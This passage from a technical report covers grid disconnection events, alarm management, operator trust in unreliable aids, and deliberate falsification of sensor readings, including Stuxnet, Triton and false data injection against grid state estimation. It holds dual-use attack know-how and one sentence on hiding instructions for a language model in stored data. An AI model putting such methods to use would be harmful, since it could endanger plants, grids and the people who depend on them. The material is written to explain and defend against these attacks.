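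The counter resembles the rule that requires three high readings in a row before a trip, and it failed for a similar reason. The designers intended three dips to indicate an unreliable supply, but all three came from one fault and one programmed sequence of reconnections. The same dips reached every data centre in the area, so their counters reached three at the same time. If the reconnection attempts had been more than a minute apart, the first four dips would have come in two pairs, too far apart for the counters to reach three.

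Losing demand raises a grid's frequency, the opposite of losing generation. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, while the voltage reached 107% of normal and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. The grid suffered no serious harm.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. A line failed mechanically in northern Virginia, and relays correctly disconnected it. According to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand then switched to backup power. As in Spain, the first group of trips pushed the voltage past the threshold for a second, and another 1,099 MW disconnected. PJM gives the total as about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves, and calls the event the largest of its kind in its history.

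The settings make sense for each building, but the grid and its other users bear the consequences when many buildings disconnect at once. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by a data-centre power engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that switching to batteries costs an operator almost nothing, while losing power to the computers is very expensive. Companies copied the same designs from site to site, which made simultaneous disconnection more likely.

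### Rules for staying connected

Regulators have mainly responded by requiring equipment to ride through brief disturbances. For inverters in North America, voluntary guidance came first. NERC then wrote a mandatory standard, PRC-029-1, which FERC, the US energy regulator, approved in July 2025. It requires large solar, wind and battery plants to stay connected while voltage and frequency remain within specified ranges, but exempts some older equipment that cannot comply.

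Rules for data centres are less advanced. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

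This first set of NERC standards does not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. Texas already has ride-through rules for data centres. Its utility commission approved them in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*), and they took effect on 1 August.

Grid planners in Texas assume that a data centre disconnects when the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. They use this assumption until the operator documents what its equipment can do. All six dips in Virginia in 2024 were deeper and longer than that threshold. Some existing sites would need new equipment to stay connected through such dips, and every site that stays connected exposes its own electrical system to more of the disturbance.

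In Europe, ENTSO-E's panel recommends that renewable plants control voltage directly, that shunt reactors switch automatically and that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV. It also wants grid operators to check generators' protection settings and investigate unexpected trips during normal operation, before those settings contribute to another cascade. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

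## How operators respond to false alarms

The generators in Spain disconnected within seconds, before anyone could decide what to do. When danger develops more slowly, an alarm usually sounds first and an operator has to decide whether to believe it. Operators can err by ignoring or switching off an alarm, often because it has been false before, or by trusting an instrument or automatic system without checking it. Both errors contributed to the overflow of an acid tank at a refinery.

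### Tank 731

In *STAMP-Based Analysis of SBS Tank 731 Overflow Accident*, Leveson, Stringfellow and Thomas reconstruct the accident from the company's report and its answers to some of their questions. At 08:33 the control room operator opened a valve to drain sulphuric acid into Tank 731. The flow meter showed no flow, so a second operator went to the tank and worked the manual valves. Acid started flowing between 09:11 and 09:25, but the meter was broken and still showed nothing. The control room operator then sent a signal to close the control valve, which may have stuck open. The valve had no sensor to report its position.

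The tank had two high-level alarms. The one at 7.5 feet did not sound because its level transmitter was faulty. The transmitter had been erratic since January 2006, but nobody wrote a work order until July 2008, and the operator did not know about the fault. The other alarm, at 8.5 feet, sounded at 09:37. The operator acknowledged it, assumed the liquid was just "tickling" the sensor, and disabled the alarm about 90 seconds later. The tank overflowed at 09:50.

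The acid released sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. A gas alarm sounded at 10:00, and its reading almost immediately reached 25 parts per million, the highest value it could show. Similar alarms occurred about once a month, usually because of sampling errors or minor releases. Another unit had an emergency alarm at the same time. The second operator took 31 minutes to reach the unit, assess the leak and close the manual valves. The evacuation alarm sounded 54 minutes after the gas alarm, after workers had reported burning eyes and throats.

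The company's report said the evidence should have given the operator "a clear indication" that the tank was filling. Leveson and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because most of what the operator could see suggested it was not. The meter showed no flow, the operator had commanded the valve to close, and the lower alarm was silent, which made the higher alarm look false. Their criticism is largely fair, but the operator could have called up a graph of the tank's level on the control board. The board did not show this graph by default, so displaying it automatically with the alarm would be a better remedy than telling operators to be more careful.

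Lost trust explains only part of this case. The monthly false alarms help explain the slow response to the gas, but there is no record of frequent false alarms from the tank's level sensor. The operator rejected the level sensor's alarm mainly because of misplaced trust in the flow meter.

### Alarm floods

An operator can also miss an important alarm because too many others sound at once. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and it can happen even when none of the alarms are false.

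The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm upset the plant that morning. Operators kept one unit running, and liquid hydrocarbons built up in a vessel because its outlet valve was shut. The control system showed this valve as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The displays also gave no overview of the process that might have revealed the contradiction.

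Official investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. An operator who needed 30 seconds to read and check each alarm could have checked only 22. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but it also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed for safety, and the attempts to keep the unit running.

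Two widely used documents give benchmarks for alarm rates per operator. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation.

| Situation | Alarm rate | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than one in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| | One in 5 minutes | Manageable |
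| | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| Long-term average (ISA-18.2) | About 6 an hour | Very likely acceptable |
| | About 12 an hour | Most that is manageable |

ISA-18.2 also suggests that operators should receive more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes less than about 1% of the time. At Milford Haven, alarms came at a rate of 250 in 10 minutes.

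One badly configured alarm can exceed these limits. With noisy readings and no deadband, the alarm on the example fuel tank would start about every five seconds, or 120 times in 10 minutes. A plant can also meet the benchmarks when most of its alarms are false, because the benchmarks count alarms whether or not they were justified. One false alarm every 10 minutes adds up to 144 a day.

### Experiments with unreliable warnings

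Psychologists have tried to measure how often a warning system can be wrong before people would do better without it. The best-known estimate comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They collected experiments in which people did a task both with and without an imperfect automatic aid, and could always see the underlying data. They scored each of 35 comparisons by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Below that reliability, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than to improve it.

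Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with stricter methods. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because these lacked a proper comparison with unaided performance, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect instead of only whether it was statistically significant. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave this line:

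effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect is measured in standard deviations of performance and is zero at a reliability of 65%. This is close to the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group. Without those two studies, the data would show no crossover. The 12 studies date from 1999 to 2010, and their participants included students, pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers, but no plant operators. The 70% figure is therefore weak support for any rule about industrial alarms.

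The definition of reliability is a further problem. Both reviews use the share of all judgements that are correct, including the times when the aid rightly stays silent:

reliability = (true alarms + correct silences) ÷ all judgements

In the earlier example of a plant where only 9% of trips are justified, the system makes one comparison a second, or about 315 million in ten years, and ten of them are wrong. Its reliability by this formula is almost 100%, even though most of its trips are false. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the aircraft-conflict warning they assessed. It passed the 65% mark when they counted the aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, but failed when they left those out.

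Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between the share of alarms that are true and performance. In one visual search experiment, only 23% of the aid's alerts were true, yet participants still did much better with it than without it. Checking a false alert may have taken them little effort, but it might be more disruptive for a control room operator with other work to do.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) is a detailed technical report on one of the two studies that found harm. In the study, 32 students steered a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to report it. The researchers divided the students into four groups with different aids. Performance is given as d′, a score for how well people distinguish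 real failures from normal operation, where zero means guessing.

| Aid | Errors by the aid in 80 trials | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 |
| Always correct | None | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 missed failures | 2.61 |

Both unreliable aids were right 60% of the time, but the one that gave false alarms hurt performance more. The group with the miss-prone aid did not perform significantly worse than the group with no aid.

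Most of the harm in this experiment came from students believing false alarms, even though the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect. Students who received many false alarms reported a failure in 35% of them, compared with 8% of the trials in which nothing was wrong and the aid was silent. The usual explanation for such harm, the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alarms, does not fit these results well. The same students still confirmed 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% in the group whose aid was always correct. Believing false alarms could also undermine any safeguard that relies on a person to approve an automatic system's proposals, including those of AI.

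Students whose aid gave false alarms also steered worse than students with the perfect aid even while the aid was silent, which suggests that they kept looking away to check the gauge.

People can also underuse a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a d′ of 3 that also indicated the certainty of its judgments. Their performance with the aid was close to that of the worst mathematical model used for comparison, and they combined information less efficiently than pairs of people working together.

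### The false earthquake warning of December 2025

Some warnings leave no time to check them. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), detects the first weak waves of an earthquake and sends alerts before the stronger shaking arrives. On the morning of 4 December 2025, it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. The automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025) predicted moderate shaking in Carson City in about 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno in about 12.

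At first, officials said that at least four stations had detected ground motion, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. USGS later reported in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) that three of the five stations involved gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer, and the fifth picked up local city noise. As with other common-cause failures, agreement among the stations was weaker evidence than it appeared. The software's safeguards against such signals failed to stop the alert.

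USGS lists only deliveries to mobile phones, through the government's emergency alerts, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. Neither its account nor the press reports mention any machinery acting on the warning. However, a ShakeAlert signal can automatically slow BART trains in the San Francisco area to 27 miles per hour, according to BART's earthquake drill announcement, *October 16* (2025). It is unclear whether the December alert met the threshold for slowing trains, since the predicted shaking was only "weak" in Sacramento, which is closer to Carson City than the Bay Area is.

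Automatic responses are becoming more common. The *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026), from the state's emergency agency, Cal OES, describes a project to open the doors of seven fire stations automatically so that shaking cannot jam them shut. It also describes planned pilot projects that could shut valves, cut power to control panels and alert air traffic control to delay landings. False alarms do very little harm when they only open a door, but they can stop a plant if they close a valve.

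The false alert probably gives people little reason to distrust the system. MyShake's operators said it had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and a project scientist quoted in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) called this the first mistaken warning in that time. On those figures, over 99% of alerts have been genuine. After the false alert, staff temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which reduced the risk of another but left fewer stations to detect a real earthquake there.

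### Reducing alarms without missing events

The main objection to reducing alarms is that the system will miss more real events, as the disconnected stations illustrate. Some methods, such as raising a threshold or lengthening a delay, do have this effect.

Even so, an aid prone to false alarms can do more harm than one prone to misses, as it did in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Students using the miss-prone aid noticed 95% of the failures it missed. But they had only one gauge to watch, whereas a plant operator may be responsible for hundreds of measurements and depend on alarms for most of them.

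Grouping alarms that share a cause also reduces the load on operators, without making the sensors less sensitive. If a pump stops, separate alarms may go off for the stopped motor, low flow, low pressure and a falling level further along the pipe. The control system can show one alarm for the pump and list the others beneath it. The operator still learns of the failure just as quickly, but a second fault with similar symptoms, such as a leak in the same pipe, could stay hidden in the list.

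Prioritising keeps every alarm but makes the urgent ones stand out. ISA-18.2 suggests giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. At Milford Haven, 87% of the 2,040 configured alarms had high priority, so operators could learn almost nothing from the label. Prioritising also depends on a hazard study that identifies the critical alarms. At Tank 731 the company had classed none of the alarms as critical. It told Leveson and colleagues that its hazard study had probably overlooked them because operators filled the tank only occasionally.

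Suppression by plant state turns off alarms that are irrelevant in current conditions, such as a low-flow alarm when operators have deliberately stopped the pump. This can remove many alarms during shutdowns and restarts, but it works only if the control system has correct information about the plant's state. At Tank 731, a rule that suppressed the high-level alarm whenever the inlet valve was supposed to be closed would have silenced the one correct warning. At Texas City, where operators routinely let the level rise above the alarm point during startups, suppressing the alarm for every startup would have had the same effect. Alarms that protect against overfilling therefore need to stay active whenever liquid could enter the vessel, even if the controls indicate that it cannot.

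## How sensor readings are falsified deliberately

At Tank 731, a broken flow meter misled the operator by accident. Someone who falsifies a reading on purpose can choose when the error starts, its size and its direction. This makes spoofing harder to plan for than a random fault. Maintenance records can show how often sensors drift or freeze, but not how likely someone is to make three sensors agree on the same false level.

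### Where the false value enters

An attacker can falsify a reading at several points between the fuel in a tank and the number the controller uses. The point they choose determines what access they need and which checks still work.

| Entry point | Access needed | Checks that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity around the sensor | The place where the sensor measures | A sensor elsewhere, or one for a related quantity |
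| Sensor electronics | The area around the sensor or its cables, or its supply chain | A sensor of a different design that the attack does not affect |
| Communication link | The cable or network | A gauge at the instrument, or a cryptographic check of each message |
| Controller or database | The program or the stored data | Instruments and trips that do not depend on that controller |
| Shared time signal | The area around the receiver, or the server that distributes the time | An independent clock, or protection that uses only local measurements |

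An attacker can produce a misleading reading without tampering with the sensor, by changing the physical quantity it measures. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in their computer security review *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), give the example of warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer. The reading is correct for the air at the sensor but wrong for the rest of the room. A better sensor would not help, nor would three sensors side by side, because they would all warm up together.

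Attacks on the electronics make the sensor itself report a false value. Most research concerns interference that needs no contact with the sensor, such as sound, light or radio waves. Someone in the supply chain can also alter the circuit before the plant buys the sensor.

An attacker can replace a correct value as it travels over the communication link to the controller. Cryptography is a good defence against this because the controller can reject altered messages. But it protects only the digital part of the path. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself. If interference makes the sensor read 7.0 metres when the tank is at 9.2, the false reading still passes the cryptographic check.

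An attacker can change a value in a controller or database after it has arrived safely, or change the program that uses it. This happened by accident at the Hatch nuclear plant in 2008, when zeros in the data caused seven valves to close. An attacker could also hide instructions for a language model in text stored in a database.

A false time signal can cause trouble even when every measured value is correct. Some protective relays compare the currents at the two ends of a power line, which should nearly match if the line is healthy. The relay has to compare measurements from the same moment, and distant devices often get the time from satellites. On a 60 Hz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured wave by 21.6 degrees, which creates an apparent difference between the two ends:

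apparent difference ÷ line current = 2 × sin(21.6° ÷ 2) ≈ 0.37

The relay would calculate that more than a third of the current was missing and might trip a healthy line. A relay that measures only the size of the current at its own end would not make this error.

### Why sensors respond to the wrong kind of energy

Many sensors produce a very weak electrical signal. An amplifier enlarges it, a filter removes some of the noise, and a converter turns it into numbers. Yan and colleagues call this sequence a "chain of blind trust" because each component treats whatever it receives as valid.

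*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later review, divides the unwanted responses into two types. In an out-of-range response, the sensor picks up the right kind of energy but outside its intended limits. For example, a microphone can pick up ultrasound, which people cannot hear. In a cross-field response, a different kind of energy produces the signal. Laser light can move a microphone's membrane, and any wire in a circuit can act as an antenna. Sound can also shake the tiny moving mass inside some motion sensors at its natural frequency, as if the whole device were moving.

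Very strong signals can also saturate a sensor, so that its output stays at the maximum.

For automatic control, the most troublesome response is one that turns rapid interference into a steady error. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant. A real one also responds slightly to the square of the input:

output = a × input + b × input²

Suppose that interference swings evenly between +A and −A in a smooth wave. The first term averages zero, because the positive and negative halves cancel. The square is never negative, and its average is A² ÷ 2, so the interference leaves a lasting shift:

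shift = b × A² ÷ 2

If interference raises the fuel tank's level reading by 10 centimetres, interference with twice the amplitude raises it by 40. A filter placed after the amplifier removes the rapid swings but keeps the shift, which looks exactly like a real change in level. Trip delays and averaging don't help against this shift, just as they don't help against drift.

The analog-to-digital converter can also turn a vibration into a constant error in the reading the controller receives. It samples the signal at intervals, and a disturbance that repeats a whole number of times between samples has the same value at each sample.

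Ordinary testing often misses these responses. According to Xiao and colleagues, manufacturers mainly test how accurately a sensor measures what it was built to measure. Tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain ranges, and data sheets do not list the remaining weaknesses.

### What laboratory experiments have found

In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) used the amplifier effect to control equipment's temperature readings from outside. They tested three common types of temperature sensor in an infant incubator, laboratory equipment, 3D printers and small controllers for heating and cooling. The false readings made the incubator heat its cabin to 38.5°C or cool it to 29°C, both dangerous for a newborn, without setting off its temperature alarms.

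The other devices accepted false values too. One controller's reading rose by as much as 32.9°C. A 3D printer reported a disconnected part under one kind of interference, but under another it showed a reading 10°C too high without any warning. Tu and colleagues also found that interference affected similar sensors in similar ways when they were close together, so someone can deliberately cause a common-cause failure.

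The results show the effect is real but are weaker evidence about industrial plants. Most of the controllers were consumer products, and Tu and colleagues note that some high-precision instruments have extra isolation and filtering. They also assumed the attacker could watch the temperature display or the heating lights while adjusting the interference.

Solar inverters are closer to the equipment in this report's grid incidents. *Hall Spoofing* (Barua and Al Faruque, 2020) examines a sensor that measures an electric current by the magnetic field the current produces. An outside magnetic field falsifies the reading by adding to the field the sensor is meant to measure. In tests on a commercial inverter, the false readings changed its output voltage by up to 34% and its power by up to 38%.

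That inverter was rated at 140 watts, less than many single rooftop panels. Barua and Al Faruque only discussed whether the attack would be feasible on a 100-kilowatt inverter. Their warning that such an attack might black out a weak grid rests on a simulation of a 2.3-megawatt grid. The solar output lost in the worst Blue Cut disturbance was about 500 times the size of that simulated grid.

*ReThink* (2024) describes another simulation, in which false grid readings pushed a solar inverter past its own protective threshold and it shut down. An attacker needs much less precision to cause a spurious trip like this than to steer the inverter to a chosen output. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) covers a case that is harder for defenders, in which the false values are designed to pass a consistency check.

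More recent research covers supply-chain attacks. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes sensor circuits with a hidden alteration that is activated by a particular physical signal. Until then, the sensor measures normally, so a technician calibrating it would find nothing wrong. Once activated, the alteration can make the sensor stop working or report fixed or changing false values. Buying redundant sensors from different suppliers would make it harder to compromise all of them.

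Yan and colleagues tried to replace this case-by-case work with a general method. They broke attacks into steps, such as getting energy into the circuit and turning it into a steady error, and found that most attacks need fewer than five steps. A defence has to block only one step. They argue that steps known from experiments on microphones in 2013 and drone gyroscopes in 2015 could have predicted a 2017 attack on accelerometers. This is a weak test of the method, since they already knew about the 2017 attack. They also predicted that sound could falsify the readings of magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. Five years later, Xiao and colleagues still listed that possibility as unexplored.

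### How false readings affect a whole system

A false reading does not always cause a dangerous action. Xiao and colleagues point out that a feedback controller is unaffected by many rapid disturbances because the equipment reacts too slowly to follow them. A steady error, however, still moves the equipment the wrong way. For example, a false motion reading can make a camera stabilizer shake the camera.

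Errors can also build up when a sensor measures a rate of change. If a flow meter on the fuel tank reads 1 cubic metre an hour too low, and the controller adds up the flow to estimate the volume, the estimate is 8 cubic metres too low after eight hours.

Using several sensors makes an attack harder, especially if they work in different ways. But Xiao and colleagues warn that redundancy does not stop interference that travels through a shared power cable, because the interference can reach every sensor. Software that combines sensors may also rely mostly on whichever one has the lowest estimated uncertainty. For example, researchers showed that false satellite navigation signals could dominate a self-driving car's position estimate when its other sensors were uncertain. Systems that use trained models to interpret images or sound resist some crude interference, but an attacker can look for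 inputs that the model misinterprets.

Several defences target the interference directly. Shielding and filters weaken it before it reaches the amplifier, and optical fibre removes the electrical cable that could pick it up. Tu and colleagues built a prototype detector that looks for the interfering signal instead of judging whether the temperature is plausible. Yan and colleagues describe a defence for radar level gauges and other sensors that send out a signal. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments, and anything that looks like an echo during the pause must come from another source.

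The evidence for most defences is poor. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 papers on deliberate electromagnetic interference and found that most proposed defences had not been tested experimentally. Many papers just list countermeasures at the end, which makes the problem seem easy to fix. Shielding, for example, can fail against a stronger signal, and it adds weight and cost.

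Jiang and colleagues also criticize the attack research, noting that many experiments work only at close range and that differences in equipment make the results hard to compare. Disrupting a sensor is much easier than making it report a chosen value. Nearly all the studies assume that an attacker seeking precise control can observe the sensor's output, which may be unrealistic inside a guarded plant.

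### Evidence from working plants

Confirmed cases of someone using interference to falsify an industrial sensor's readings are very rare, and the three reviews rely mainly on laboratory experiments. Jiang and colleagues write that reported and suspected attacks have grown rapidly, but their figure of more than 70 since 2013 is the number of research papers on attacks.

Some real cases may have gone unrecognised, because the sensor works normally again once the interference stops, and a technician who finds no fault may blame noise. Still, accidental errors are far better documented. In the French ministry's sample alone, faulty sensors contributed to nearly 200 accidents. An operator who sees a strange reading should therefore suspect drift, dirt or poor calibration long before sabotage, unless there are other signs of an intruder.

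The two best-known attacks in this area, Stuxnet and Triton, both entered through controllers.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium gas, arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. The most detailed technical account is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), which analyses both the code and photographs of the plant's control screens.

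Langner found two attacks. The earlier one targeted the system that protected the centrifuges from high pressure. It was in a version of the code that someone submitted to a virus-scanning service in 2007. The malicious code placed itself between the controller's inputs and its normal program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The normal program kept running, but it received the old values and its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and any alarms in the software received the same recording.

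The plant also had separate pressure controllers that opened exhaust valves when the pressure got too high. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet recalibrated their sensors so that any pressure looked normal. If so, this is the part of the attack closest to sensor spoofing. The rest of the deception took place inside the main controller, so additional sensors connected to that controller would not have exposed it, but a mechanical gauge on the pipe would have shown the pressure rising.

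The later attack, from 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner found that Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program during this attack, rather than replaying recorded values as many accounts say. The controller's memory therefore kept the last speeds from before the attack, which would have looked right because the speed was normally constant. Staff in the hall could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

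The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports a major problem that directly affected at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010. Those cascades would have held about 1,800 centrifuges, though some may not have broken. Centrifuges at Natanz also failed without any attack, at rates of up to 10% a year. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers were infected, and that the 2009 problems could have had another cause.

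### Triton

In 2017, the Triton attackers targeted the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Their software tried to reprogram the controllers that decide when to shut the plant down, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022). The attackers did not falsify a sensor reading, but with altered logic the system might have failed to act (a missed demand) even if the sensors had correctly reported a dangerous condition.

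The attempt failed because the safety controllers checked their own code. When the check found a problem, the system shut the process down safely. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, an executive at Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, said that the attackers probably did not intend a shutdown and that the malware would probably have gone unnoticed without one.

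The plant's staff did not recognise the attack at first. According to Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack*, there were two shutdowns a couple of months apart, and investigators were called in only after the second. Jeffries and colleagues also report that the company's usual support staff could not identify the failures as a security problem, and that the company consulted specialists only after the failures recurred. The attackers had been in the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety system.

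If the process was running normally, these shutdowns count as spurious trips. The company lost production because of them, but they also exposed the attackers. A plant that restarts after a trip without finding the cause may therefore miss its only warning of an attack.

The attackers' final aim is not publicly known. In 2022 the US Department of Justice charged an employee of a Russian research institute with designing and deploying the software. Jeffries and colleagues blame poor separation between the refinery's networks and security practices that left the safety controllers open to reprogramming. They recommend allowing program changes only during authorised work and sounding an alarm whenever a safety controller enters programming mode.

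## Detecting falsified readings

The Triton attack failed because the safety controllers could check their own code. A level reading has no reference copy to check it against. But software can often calculate what the reading should be from other measurements and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. For a tank, the calculation needs only the flows and the floor area:

predicted level = last reading + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

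Suppose the example fuel tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and the pump delivers 2 cubic metres a minute. The level should then rise by 2 centimetres a minute. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction is the residual. Noise and small model errors keep it from being exactly zero, so the detector needs a rule for how large it may get.

### Two tests on the residual

The single-sample test looks at each residual separately, ignoring its sign:

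alarm if |residual| > threshold

The cumulative-sum test adds up the residuals over time, after subtracting a fixed allowance from each one:

new sum = old sum + |residual| − allowance (or zero, if the result is negative)

alarm if the sum > threshold

Engineers make the allowance slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the sum usually stays near zero. The sum resets to zero after an alarm.

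Suppose the gauge sticks while the tank is filling, as at Buncefield. Each minute the model predicts a rise of 2 centimetres and the reading shows none, so the residual is always 2 centimetres. A single-sample test with a threshold of 5 centimetres never raises an alarm. A cumulative-sum test with an allowance of 1 centimetre and a threshold of 10 centimetres raises one after 11 minutes, when the true level has risen by 22 centimetres. At Taum Sauk, where the displayed level stayed flat while two pumps were running, the residual would have been much larger.

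Neither test would detect a sensor that drifts by 2 centimetres a month, because the error in any one minute is far below the allowance. As with two sensors that disagree, an alarm doesn't show whether the level or the flow reading is wrong.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, tried both tests on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The plant adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7. When the researchers falsified the pH reading so that the acid pump kept running, both tests raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore stop commands while reporting that it had stopped, only the cumulative-sum test raised an alarm. They caution that such successes prove little, because an attacker who knows about the detector would choose a less obvious attack.

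### False data in grid state estimation

Grid operators apply the same idea to a whole network. State estimation combines readings from many meters to work out the grid's condition, mainly the timing of the voltage wave at each connection point. There are more meters than unknowns, so the software can check whether the readings are consistent with each other. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), the full version of a paper presented in 2009, showed that some false readings can pass this check.

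The standard simplified model is:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the unknown state and e the measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that gives what each meter should read for any state. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the total residual, which is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals:

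alarm if ‖z − Hx̂‖ > threshold

In the simplest case, three equally accurate meters measure a line whose true flow is 100 megawatts. The best estimate of the flow is the average of their readings.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Total residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 130, 100, 100 | 110 | 20, −10, −10 | 24.5 |
| 130, 130, 100 | 120 | 10, 10, −20 | 24.5 |
| 130, 130, 130 | 130 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

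A common remedy after an alarm is to discard the meter with the largest residual and estimate again. This removes the false meter and gives the correct flow of 100 when only one reading is false, but when two are false it removes the only correct meter and gives 130. Power engineers knew that related errors could mislead the software in this way and developed better methods for finding several bad meters at once. But according to Liu and colleagues, all of those methods used the same residual test to decide whether anything was wrong. The readings in the last row of the table pass that test.

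The same thing can happen in a large grid. If someone adds a list of false amounts a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the estimate shifts by exactly c. The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the residual from before the attack, so any readings that passed the test still pass it. In the example, c is 30. The false readings describe a state the grid could be in, so a stricter threshold would not help.

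To carry out the attack, the attacker has to know the current H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker also has to control enough meters, many of which are inside guarded substations. With m meters and n unknowns, controlling more than m − n meters is always enough, which in the example means all three. In a large grid, far fewer can be enough, because each unknown affects only some of the meters. In simulations of a test grid with 300 connection points, Liu and colleagues usually needed to control 10 of the 1,122 meters to change one unknown by a chosen amount.

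Those results come from a linear model, which is less accurate for large grids. Liu and colleagues also point out that experienced operators may notice something is wrong. A false estimate does not trip a line by itself, since protective relays use their own measurements, but it could lead operators to a bad decision.

Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) responded to the 2009 paper in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showing that protecting a set of "basic" measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. The protected meters must be enough to determine every unknown by themselves, so that any false state conflicts with at least one of them. In the three-meter example, one protected meter is enough, because an attacker who raises the other two produces the readings in the third row of the table, which trigger an alarm.

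A large grid needs at least one protected meter for each unknown, which is expensive. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) gives a fast way to choose which meters to protect. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, object that most such defences assume some meters can be fully protected. They propose making the risk to each meter depend on how much the operator spends on it. This is more realistic because even a meter that encrypts its messages can report a false value if interference reaches its sensor.

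### How far an undetected attacker can move a plant

If an attacker always stays below the alarm threshold, every detector has a detection rate of zero, and comparing detection rates says nothing about which is better. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure how far such an attacker could push the plant in a given time. They set this against the average time between false alarms:

average time between false alarms = duration of normal operation ÷ number of false alarms

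Lowering the threshold reduces how much an attacker can change without being detected, but it causes more false alarms. If two detectors produce the same number of false alarms, the better one allows less undetected change.

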